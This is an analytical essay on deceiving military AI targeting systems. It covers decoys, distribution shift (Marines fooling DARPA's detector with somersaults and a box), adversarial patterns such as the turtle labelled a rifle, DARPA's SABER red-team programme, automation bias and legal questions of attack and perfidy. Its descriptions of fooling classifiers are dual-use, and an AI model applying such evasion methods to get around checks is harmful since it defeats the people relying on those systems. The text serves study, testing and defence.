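Even when a drone carries target-recognition software, it is hard to tell why it missed. Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the drone's tracker takes over, the vehicle releases smoke, and the drone hits the ground ten metres away. The smoke may have broken the track, or the tracker may have moved to the warm edge of the cloud. But the pilot may have marked the wrong spot, or a gust may have pushed the drone aside. The drone has destroyed itself along with any recording on board, and the pilot's copy of the video stops when the link fails.

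It is also hard to tell whether thermal covers, dummies or infrared lamps fooled a drone's software. To blame the software with confidence, an investigator would need its detection scores from the last seconds of flight and, ideally, results from a series of attacks on similar targets without the countermeasure. The army that owns the drone may have this data, but the enemy can see only which drones miss, not why, and publishing the data would reveal which countermeasures work.

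### A false call from a trench

Some officers want to use deception against software. In June 2026, Turner Shaw argued in Small Wars Journal that hiding better is no longer enough, because an enemy can locate radio transmissions and watch any movement with thermal cameras. Shaw wants small units to train in deception and to manage what the enemy sees. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) counts artificial intelligence and uncrewed systems among six technologies changing military deception.

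Maurin agrees with Shaw and goes further, arguing that armies should plan deception as one system, from the smallest unit up to the corps, and direct it at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as at the enemy commander. He would judge it by whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether it gives friendly troops more freedom to act.

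His best example is a fake radio call rather than a decoy. On the night of 5 January 2025, his command post did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held a trench at Kotlyne, near Pokrovsk. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench. The call had revealed who held the position without losses. His unit later used the same method to pretend that it still held ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

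Maurin took part in this deception and watched the reaction on camera, so it is better documented than many war stories, although he is the only source for it. It deceived soldiers who had intercepted a radio call. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. This admission is more credible because he founded a decoy company and would gain from claiming more.

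He hypothesises that a decoy might affect a classifier in two ways. An unfamiliar false signature might deceive the classifier until its developers have collected confirmed examples and trained it to recognise the fake. If the decoy fails to deceive it, rejecting the decoy might still use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention.

In the AIM-9P trial, a seeker built to reject American flares followed unfamiliar Soviet ones, which gives some support to the idea that a decoy works best while it is new. But that seeker used fixed tests, and a neural network may generalise better or worse. The idea that decoys can overload the classifier is less convincing, because a single-pass detector like YOLO takes about as long to process twenty dummy tanks as one real one. The dummies instead take up the time of the people who check its reports, or use up weapons if nobody checks.

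The value of a new decoy would then depend on how long the enemy takes to learn to recognize it. Each use gives the enemy recordings and perhaps wreckage to train on, so decoys that an army uses every day may lose their effect sooner than those it saves for an important attack. Russia's radar decoys partly avoid this problem, because knowing more about the Gerbera does not help a crew whose radar cannot distinguish it from an armed drone.

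## How reliable is a weapon when its opponent adapts?

Just as a decoy loses value when the enemy learns to recognise it, an unchanged weapon becomes less reliable as its opponents learn what it misses. A manufacturer's claim that a system is "90 per cent accurate" therefore describes its performance only in particular tests against particular targets. Even for those tests, the figure doesn't show which errors the system made or how common real targets were.

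### Ten attackers among ten thousand

Suppose a guard system with a thermal camera sees 10,000 harmless warm objects in a year, such as deer, farmers and sun-warmed rocks, and 10 attackers. It detects 90 per cent of the attackers and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the harmless objects. That makes 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are right. In general,

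share of alarms that are right = d × T / (d × T + f × H)

where T is the number of real targets, H the number of harmless objects, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

The system classifies 9,909 of the 10,010 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would let in every attacker.

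The base rate is the share of real targets among everything a system sees. Tests seldom have the same base rate as the field, because testers would have to wait a year for 10 attackers. If they show the system 1,000 attackers and 1,000 harmless objects, with the same software and settings as at the fence, it raises 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are right. To make even half the alarms right at the fence, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent without missing any more attackers.

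An opponent can also lower the base rate by adding decoys. If 500 decoys each have a 20 per cent chance of causing an alarm, the false alarms double and only about 4 per cent of alarms are correct. The guards, who were already checking eleven false alarms for every real one, then have more reason to stop checking.

A detection rate alone, like a single accuracy figure, is not enough to judge a detector. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, compared 14 neural networks that detect small targets in infrared images. When they trained the networks on one dataset and tested them on another, the network that found the most targets (94 per cent) also had the highest false-alarm rate. It wrongly marked about 44 pixels per 256 × 256 image, compared with about 4 for the network with the fewest.

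### Fifty armed drones and fifty decoys

Air defence crews may face as many decoys as weapons, as Ukrainian crews sometimes do. Suppose 50 armed drones and 50 decoys approach, and the crew's software can use either of two thresholds for firing. The rates here are invented, and the results are averages:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of armed drones fired at | 95% | 80% |
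| Share of decoys fired at | 90% | 20% |
| Total engagements | 92.5 | 50 |
| Engagements against armed drones | 51% | 80% |
| Armed drones that pass without a shot | 2.5 | 10 |

Advertising the share of useful engagements would make the strict threshold look much better, even though it is much worse for the people under the 10 drones.

The better choice depends partly on the price of a shot. If every shot hits and costs $500,000, like the missile in the previous chapter's example, the loose threshold uses 42.5 more missiles, worth about $21 million, and stops 7.5 more armed drones. Each extra drone stopped costs about $2.8 million, which is worth paying to protect a power station but perhaps not an empty warehouse. With interceptors at $2,500 each, the cost falls to about $14,000, so recognising decoys matters less and the crew may as well fire at nearly everything.

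A limited stock of interceptors can make the strict threshold the better choice. If the crew has only 60 interceptors and the drones arrive in random order, it uses all 60 under the loose threshold and stops about 31 armed drones. Under the strict threshold, it uses only 50 and stops 40. The American system against long-range nuclear missiles has the same problem, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). It has 44 interceptors and would have to fire several at each credible target. Because the system cannot reliably distinguish warheads from decoys, the society expects a larger attack with good countermeasures to exhaust the stock quickly.

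The attacker chooses the mix of decoys and real targets, so a threshold that suits one raid may not suit the next. With 150 decoys instead of 50, the share of useful engagements under the strict threshold falls from 80 to 57 per cent, even though the software recognises decoys just as well.

### What 59 successes prove

These calculations take the error rates as known, but testers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. If a weapon fails in 5 per cent of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 trials, that is

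0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

Testers who see 59 successes in a row can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, because a weapon with a failure rate of 5 per cent or more would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a run. The weapon may still have failed outside these trials, and it could fail in the sixtieth.

Stronger claims need far more trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If the weapon fails once, showing a rate below 5 per cent takes 93 trials instead of 59.

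Expensive weapons are rarely tested 59 times. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests of the missile defence system in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each, so 59 tests would cost $12 billion to $18 billion. Even if all 20 had succeeded, they would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 14 per cent. The society concludes that the system has not proved reliable even in carefully scripted tests.

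The society adds that the agency in charge has little incentive to make the tests harder, because they are the most visible sign of what the system can do. The public does not know whether any test has included a tumbling warhead, which is harder for the sensors to recognise because its brightness changes as it turns.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten runs on one afternoon share the same weather, camera and target, so they provide less evidence than ten runs on ten different days. A common correction is

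effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per day and ρ measures how alike the results from one day are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 60 runs over 6 days and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 60 / 5.5, or about 11. Eleven successes support only a failure rate below about 24 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the 6,000 images from the trials of the infrared coat, which show only eight people.

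An intelligent opponent causes a more serious problem. Suppose a weapon works perfectly in 99 out of 100 situations and always fails in the remaining one. Testers who pick situations at random have a 55 per cent chance of never meeting the bad one in 59 trials. They would correctly report a low failure rate, since the true average is 1 per cent. That average is

failure rate = sum over all situations of (share of the situation × failure rate in that situation)

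Testing can only estimate the weapon's failure rate in each situation. The opponent influences how often each situation occurs, and one who discovers the situation in which the weapon always fails can create it in every attack. This raises the overall failure rate from 1 to 100 per cent. The 59 successes remain valid, but only for the mix of situations in the test.

### Somersaults and a cardboard box

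A squad of US Marines found a way to evade an AI detection system within a day. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retold it in January 2023. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing the system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to touch the robot without being detected.

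Eight Marines tried to evade the system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled hearing them giggle the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

The software was trained on data that showed people walking, so a rolling body or a moving box did not resemble anything it had learned to report. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used. The Marines caused it deliberately, without computing a pattern or seeing the network's scores. However, they knew what the training data contained, which an enemy normally would not.

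The formula from the previous section also works for failures. Eight misses in eight attempts imply, at 95 per cent confidence, a detection rate below 31 per cent against tricks of this kind. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the Marines who moved in pairs did not make independent attempts. The story also gives no false-alarm rate and no detection rate for people who simply walked up, so we cannot tell from it how well the system did its ordinary task.

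Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. The developers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data. But the Marines could then have tried something else, and Scharre expects there will always be cases at the edge of what an algorithm has learned.

### Right 25 per cent of the time

A second well-known story comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. In December 2021 he described an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked at several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent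 of the time.

The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence in its answers on the new data, where it was mostly wrong. Simpson did not give it as the accuracy with the first sensor, though people often retell the story as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 per cent. Defense One reports only that the program had performed well under the original conditions. The 25 per cent came from a test with a different sensor, not from use in the field, although Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions".

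For a weapon, the gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy matters more than the low accuracy itself. If a program's confidence were well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it rated at 90 per cent would be right, and a commander could set a sensible threshold for firing. With this program, a rule to fire only above 85 per cent confidence might have allowed nearly every wrong answer through. Sensor fusion has the same problem if it gives more weight to the sensor that reports higher confidence.

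Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the failure. Simpson also did not give the number of images. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes this kind of failure to training data that rely too heavily on one type of image or one angle. Defense One adds that militaries have difficulty avoiding this problem. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, but armed forces often have plenty of images from one angle and few from any other. They also have few opportunities to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles.

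### Newer tests

Both stories are several years old, and each comes from one official's account. Newer experiments with modern networks are better documented and show the same weakness, though it is usually milder.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested camouflage on a network that recognises military vehicles. They trained the network on 360 ordinary photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. Its mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.87 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 0.57 on vehicles under branches, nets or multispectral covers.

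The vehicles in these photographs were close and mostly easy to see, so the network lost precision mainly by confusing similar vehicles, such as different kinds of tank. Such errors might not much affect a weapon that attacks any armoured vehicle, but they would affect one that has to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones.

A shift can be just as damaging when nobody is hiding anything. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to find vehicles in infrared pictures from drones, most of them flying at 40 to 120 metres. The table shows the network's mean average precision on familiar pictures and on pictures from two datasets it had not seen, before and after the team added training pictures from the same datasets.

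| Test pictures | No training pictures from that dataset | With imitation infrared pictures | With real infrared pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar datasets | 0.63 | – | – |
| New dataset, similar view | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| New dataset, drone at 5–20 m | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The drop from 0.63 to 0.26 overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the low-flying dataset was harder for the network even after training on real examples. It is fairer to compare 0.26 with 0.52, the score after that training, which suggests that unfamiliarity halved the score. The team made the imitation pictures by converting colour photographs of the same places with image-generating software and combining the results with plain grey versions. Training on these pictures recovered more than half of the loss, and an army could make them before flying an infrared camera over the area.

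Pang and colleagues tested 14 networks for small-target detection, and most did much worse on datasets they had not trained on. One network's score for overlap with the true targets fell from 0.84 on the dataset it had trained on to 0.21 on another.

There is less evidence from the field. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting locks on to fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. The article also repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for the US military's targeting software, Maven. It correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent. The software has probably changed since then.

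### SABER

An army cannot learn from the laboratory experiments or the anecdotes how its own vehicles would cope with a determined opponent. In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for a programme to find out, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme would build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack existing military systems under realistic conditions. The team may combine physical deception, patterns computed to fool neural networks, hacking and electronic warfare.

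DARPA's public description of its *SABER* programme states that attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This may mean that few people have tried, since DARPA adds that there is still little ability to assess fielded systems for such weaknesses. It therefore doesn't prove that the attacks work only in laboratories, as a manufacturer might claim. Without any trials, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. An army that had deceived an enemy's network in combat would also have good reason to keep it secret.

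The statement doesn't show that fielded weapons are easy to deceive either. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control of the data and access to the network's inner workings. An enemy has neither, and must also cope with distance, weather and a moving weapon. DARPA concludes that the risks are largely unknown. The evidence allows no other conclusion, though DARPA was looking for proposals and had an interest in stressing how little is known.

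The programme has two test vehicles, a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone with rotors. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of planning slides by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), lists daylight and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, satellite navigation and a vegetation measure for the ground vehicle. This list is longer than the one in the programme's published answers to bidders. The drone has a daylight camera and optionally a thermal one. The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle and make the drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions.

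Each vehicle has its own nine-month exercise, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA plans for each experiment to last at least a week and will vary the red team's knowledge of the network, from full access to almost none. This could show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker cannot see the network's scores, a question the patch studies left open.

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

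R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the ground vehicle from 20 to 8 km/h, so P is 0.4, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.6. With equal weights, the three values average 0.5, so R is 1 / 0.5, or 2. The programme requires R to rise by 20 per cent by the third experiment. If only C changed, falling to 0.35, R would rise to 2.4 and meet that requirement, although the attack slowed the vehicle no more than before. Readers of any future results would therefore need P, T and C as well as R.

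SABER has not yet produced public results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme's schedule began with these contracts, the exercise with the ground vehicle would run into 2027. Detailed results may never be published, because the work is classified as Secret and DARPA must approve any release.

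### Repeated attacks and retraining

SABER's repeated experiments reflect a view that one test before delivery is not enough. In a cycle of red-teaming and retraining, the red team looks for ways to deceive the weapon, the developers collect examples and retrain the network, and the red team attacks again. SABER covers only the attacks, not making the vehicles more robust, but DARPA will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers.

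Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the neural network. An enemy can also change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors, data links or stored training data. Retraining the network may not protect against these attacks. For instance, a network that has learned to ignore patches is no safer from a camera fault that removes a person from the image before it reaches the network.

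Retraining helps against deceptions that the developers know about. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs, without training the network on any real camouflaged vehicles. This raised its precision on camouflaged vehicles from 0.57 to 0.70, recovering a little under half of the precision lost to camouflage, without noticeably reducing performance on ordinary vehicles. Even adding plain black bars to the photographs raised it to 0.63, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

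The gains depended on how closely the artificial camouflage matched the real kind. The software drew convincing branches and nets but poor multispectral covers. After the network trained on these artificial pictures, its precision on real multispectral covers fell from 0.75 to 0.71, though so small a difference may be chance. The team then adapted the software using 14 example pairs and raised the share of artificial pictures in training. Precision on multispectral covers rose to 0.80, but overall precision on camouflaged vehicles fell from 0.70 to 0.65. An opponent who switched from multispectral covers to branches would benefit.

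A defence can also seem strong because the test attack was weak. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many early defences relied on gradient masking, which made it harder for an attacker's search to find the small changes that would lower the network's score, but didn't eliminate them. Stronger searches found these changes, which showed that the reported robustness was inflated. Researchers now commonly test defences against a standard set of varied attacks. This makes results easier to compare, but an enemy can use an attack outside the set.

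Repeated red-teaming and retraining do not necessarily remove every weakness. Suppose a network has 10 weaknesses, each round of red-teaming finds and repairs half of them, and each retraining accidentally creates 2 new ones. The number falls to 7 after the first round and 5.5 after the second, but eventually levels off at 4, where each round repairs 2 weaknesses and creates 2. These numbers are invented, and a good team may do better, but even one remaining weakness can be enough for an opponent.

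Every retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If the old network succeeded in 59 trials, the updated one may still fail in some of them. The developers can cheaply rerun the old trials in simulation, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation is realistic. Repeating them outdoors takes time and test ranges that armed forces may not have. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs constant updating. Federal News Network reports that a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force could not yet test AI as rigorously as its other weapons.

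Developers therefore have to trade off updating a weapon quickly against testing it thoroughly. If an enemy introduces a new decoy every 30 days, and the developers need 10 days to collect examples, 5 to retrain the network and 10 to test it, the weapon recognises the current decoy for only 5 days in every 30. Without the tests it would do so for 15 days, but nobody would know whether the update had made the weapon worse at something else, such as telling a farmer from a soldier. The AIM-9P trial suggests that such a weakness can easily go unnoticed.

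## Can human supervision and law contain the errors of a deceived weapon?

If testing and retraining always leave some weaknesses, something else has to limit the harm when an opponent finds one. Governments mostly point to human supervision, in which a person can watch the weapon and stop it, and to the law of armed conflict, which imposes duties on those who buy and use it. Both safeguards depend on someone realising that the weapon's information about its surroundings may be wrong.

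### What a supervisor can notice

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how problems with data make autonomous weapons fail. Some failures are certain, but nobody can predict which. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, Holland Michel calls the ways such weapons fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

A supervisor therefore has to recognise errors that nobody described in training, often within seconds. A jet drone at 800 km/h covers 2 kilometres in 9 seconds, and the supervisor has to notice the alarm, look at the picture and decide within that time. A simple formula shows how much a supervisor can help against decoys:

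share of decoys that draw fire = f × (1 − t × c)

Here f is the share of decoys that fool the software, t is the share of those cases the supervisor has time to check, and c is the share of checked errors that the supervisor catches. If f is 30 per cent, t is 50 per cent and c is 60 per cent, then 21 per cent of decoys draw fire. With time for every check, the figure falls to 12 per cent. An opponent can lower t by causing many alarms at once. (A cautious supervisor also stops some correct shots, which the formula leaves out.)

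How much a supervisor catches depends on where the deception enters the system. Someone looking at a thermal image of the computed coat would probably see a human figure with odd dark squares, even though the detector reports nothing. A guard within earshot would have noticed the two Marines under the cardboard box because they were giggling. But the hot lamp in the camera experiments faded pedestrians in the image itself, so a supervisor watching it would barely see them either. A foam drone also produces the same strong echo for a radar crew as for its software. To catch errors like these, a supervisor needs information from a source other than the deceived sensor, such as another camera or a call to a guard post.

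The best-known case of a person overruling a false alarm fits this pattern. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American nuclear missiles, apparently because their infrared sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, used information from outside the satellite system to judge the report false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed none.

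People often trust a machine's advice too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Those without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

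*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested a task closer to target identification. In a simulation, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from a human or a computer. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too readily, while those who knew least were slightly too suspicious of it. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that training helps, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and no opponent was manipulating the advice to mislead them.

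Automation bias has also killed people. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence unit shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. Nobody had tried to deceive the system in this case, but an opponent who can cause the same error deliberately may not need to fool the crew separately.

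Having people choose the targets would not eliminate these errors. In 1988, the computer of the US cruiser Vincennes correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them and shot it down, killing 290 people. The pilots who bombed dummies in Kosovo also chose their own targets. A fair comparison would give people and software the same decoys, sensors and time limits, and count both kinds of error.

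Supervision also depends on policy, which an army can change faster than it can test a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can complete a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must approve each attack. If an army dropped that requirement, earlier results with an operator would no longer measure how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing.

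### What a known weakness changes in law

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters as binding customary law.

Article 48 sets out that duty and allows military operations only against military objectives. A weapon that fires at a plywood tank in an empty field wastes ammunition but breaks no rule. The legal danger comes mainly from false targets near civilians. An honest mistake is not necessarily a violation either, but that changes when the army already knew of the weapon's weakness. If an army knows that a warm exhaust pipe can leave a human-shaped patch in its turret's image, and still places the turret beside a village without further safeguards, it will be hard for the army to argue that the next mistaken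 shooting was an accident.

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024, *International Review of the Red Cross*) cites the lawyer William Boothby's view that these duties require armed forces to do everything feasible to keep a weapon robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make its use indiscriminate.

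The words "feasible" and "known" both limit this duty. It may be feasible to add a shutter to a turret's camera but not to add radar to every disposable drone. If no repair is feasible, the commander can still choose another weapon or use this one only where there are no civilians. The word "known" gives armies an incentive not to look for weaknesses, because the duty covers only those they know about.

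Article 36 reduces that incentive by obliging a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Decoys and camouflage are ordinary in war, so a state that assumes in its review that an opponent will use neither omits circumstances that are almost certain to arise. Kwik adds that commanders may trust their organisation's review but must watch in the field for signs that an opponent has compromised the weapon.

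Retraining makes the legal review harder to keep current. In the previous chapter's example, an update took 25 of the 30 days between new decoys, so a 5-day review would use up the rest.

The defending side must also protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible (Article 58). An inflatable rocket launcher is a lawful decoy, but parking one beside a school is unacceptable.

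### When a countermeasure counts as an attack

In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they turned the turtle around. Kwik imagines an army using the same trick in war, by making an enemy's weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market. The weapon then fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. Kwik's question is which side has attacked them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

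1. Deceiving an enemy weapon is lawful in principle, and the side that fires normally remains the attacker.
2. An action can be an attack because of its violent effects, even if the action itself is peaceful.
3. A pattern that makes a weapon fire at people or property has violent effects.
4. The person who used the pattern can therefore be an attacker.
5. Whether that person is one, and whether the main duty to protect civilians passes to them, should depend on whether the harm was foreseeable.

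The second premise comes from the law on cyberattacks. Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and neither malicious code nor a printed bag is violent in itself. Lawyers increasingly judge the use of such code by its consequences, because otherwise a hacker who destroyed a building would not count as having attacked it.

One objection to the fourth premise is that the weapon's owner chose to deploy it and should bear the consequences. A bomb that misses because of a decoy is still an attack by the side that dropped it. Similarly, most people would blame a tank crew that believed a fake radio order and fired on its own troops. Kwik takes this objection seriously. However, a computed pattern may look harmless to people, so the weapon's owner has less chance of detecting the deception than the tank crew had.

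Another argument for the fourth premise is based on control. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, anyone who takes over an enemy weapon is responsible for its use, to a degree that depends on how much control they gain and for how long. A hacker who steers a drone into a crowd is clearly attacking that crowd. The designer of a pattern has much less control, perhaps over only one label for a few seconds, but in the handbag case people live or die depending on that label.

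That case differs from smoke because the harm is foreseeable. Soldiers who release smoke want a guided munition to miss but have little control over where it lands, whereas the designer of the handbag pattern has chosen both the error and the place. Foreseeability will be hard to judge in cases between these two, because most patterns work less well on unfamiliar detectors. Suppose a pattern makes the designer's own network mistake bags for rifles in 80 per cent of trials and would do the same to the enemy's in 20 per cent, but the designer knows only the first figure. Even a one-in-five risk of gunfire in a market is serious, so failing to predict the exact rate should not excuse the designer.

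Whether a countermeasure counts as an attack matters most when the danger to civilians is real but not obvious. Even if it is not an attack, its user must take constant care to spare civilians and may not use it when it will plainly cause the weapon to attack people in a crowded street. But the rule of proportionality, which requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, applies only to attacks.

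Kwik considers it debatable whether deception that only causes missed targets counts as an attack. Those who favour a broad definition could argue that hiding soldiers from a weapon damages the enemy's military capability. That seems to stretch the definition too far, since ordinary camouflage does the same and the protocol lists it among permitted ruses.

If the handbag trick works, both sides may have broken the law. The trick's designer has caused an attack on civilians. The weapon's owner still has to monitor it, intervene when something goes wrong and make it resistant to deception, because one side's violation does not release the other from its duties. Kwik worries that each side will call the other the attacker and neither will accept responsibility. Investigators would struggle to settle the dispute without the weapon's records and one of the bags, and each side has reason to withhold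 its evidence.

### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A manual on air and missile warfare that Kwik cites adds "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy". Flares, smoke, foam drones with radar lenses and the fake radio call from the trench at Kotlyne are all permitted ruses. Laser jammers are lawful too. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it exempts incidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment.

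Perfidy, by contrast, abuses the protection that the law gives civilians, the wounded, medical staff and people who surrender. Under Article 37, a fighter commits perfidy by leading the enemy to believe that the law protects him, intending to betray that belief, and then killing, injuring or capturing someone. Pretending to surrender and then shooting someone is therefore perfidy, but hiding under a net before shooting is not.

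For a neural network, this distinction can depend on the label it assigns. Kwik compares a pattern that makes soldiers invisible to a weapon with camouflage, but asks whether a pattern that makes the weapon label them as civilians is perfidy. If soldiers want only to avoid the label "soldier" and cannot see the weapon's output, the software might by chance label them as Red Cross staff without their knowing. Since perfidy requires intent, such an accident should not count as perfidy.

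The harder case is a fighter who deliberately passes as a civilian to get within range and then kills. Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence, and a turret has none. But people programmed the turret to spare civilians because the law requires it, and the fighter is exploiting that decision. The rule's purpose supports treating this as perfidy, because if fighters regularly pose as civilians, the turret's owner will be tempted to make it less cautious, which endangers real civilians.

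Kwik raises a similar question about a weapon that cancels an attack when it detects too many civilians nearby. Opposing soldiers could use a pattern to make it detect dozens of civilians who do not exist. This resembles human shielding, a serious violation, except that no real person is in danger. It differs from perfidy if the soldiers use it only to escape. Repeated use could still do harm, because it would give the weapon's owner a reason to doubt every report of civilians.

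Misusing the emblems of the Red Cross and Red Crescent is unlawful even if nobody dies as a result. Real medical crews face a related problem because a weapon with only a thermal camera may not detect a painted emblem, as paints of different colours usually emit long-wave radiation about equally well.

### The American rules on testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) addresses deceptive opponents more directly than most public rules. It requires realistic tests to show that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries using practicable countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

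This standard is demanding if taken seriously, since a series of successes against unchanging targets would not meet it. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so officials decide, usually in secret, when the evidence is good enough. Two years after this version of the directive took effect, DARPA still saw a need for its SABER programme.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security reports that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This flexibility is defensible, since a gun that intercepts missiles needs different supervision from a turret beside a village. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless called the directive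 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Under the directive, a drone that attacks a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, counts as semi-autonomous. Just Security points out that if the drones arrive 20 minutes later and the tanks have scattered, the directive does not make clear whether they may search the area for individual tanks. Decoys could widen this gap. In those 20 minutes the enemy could also have set out dummies or driven the tanks into a village, and the drones would then be acting on an operator's outdated judgement.

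On 5 June 2026, a White House memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department's website still shows the version that took effect in January 2023. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new deceptions, but they could also weaken the testing requirement, since the memorandum's stated aim is to speed up the military use of AI responsibly.

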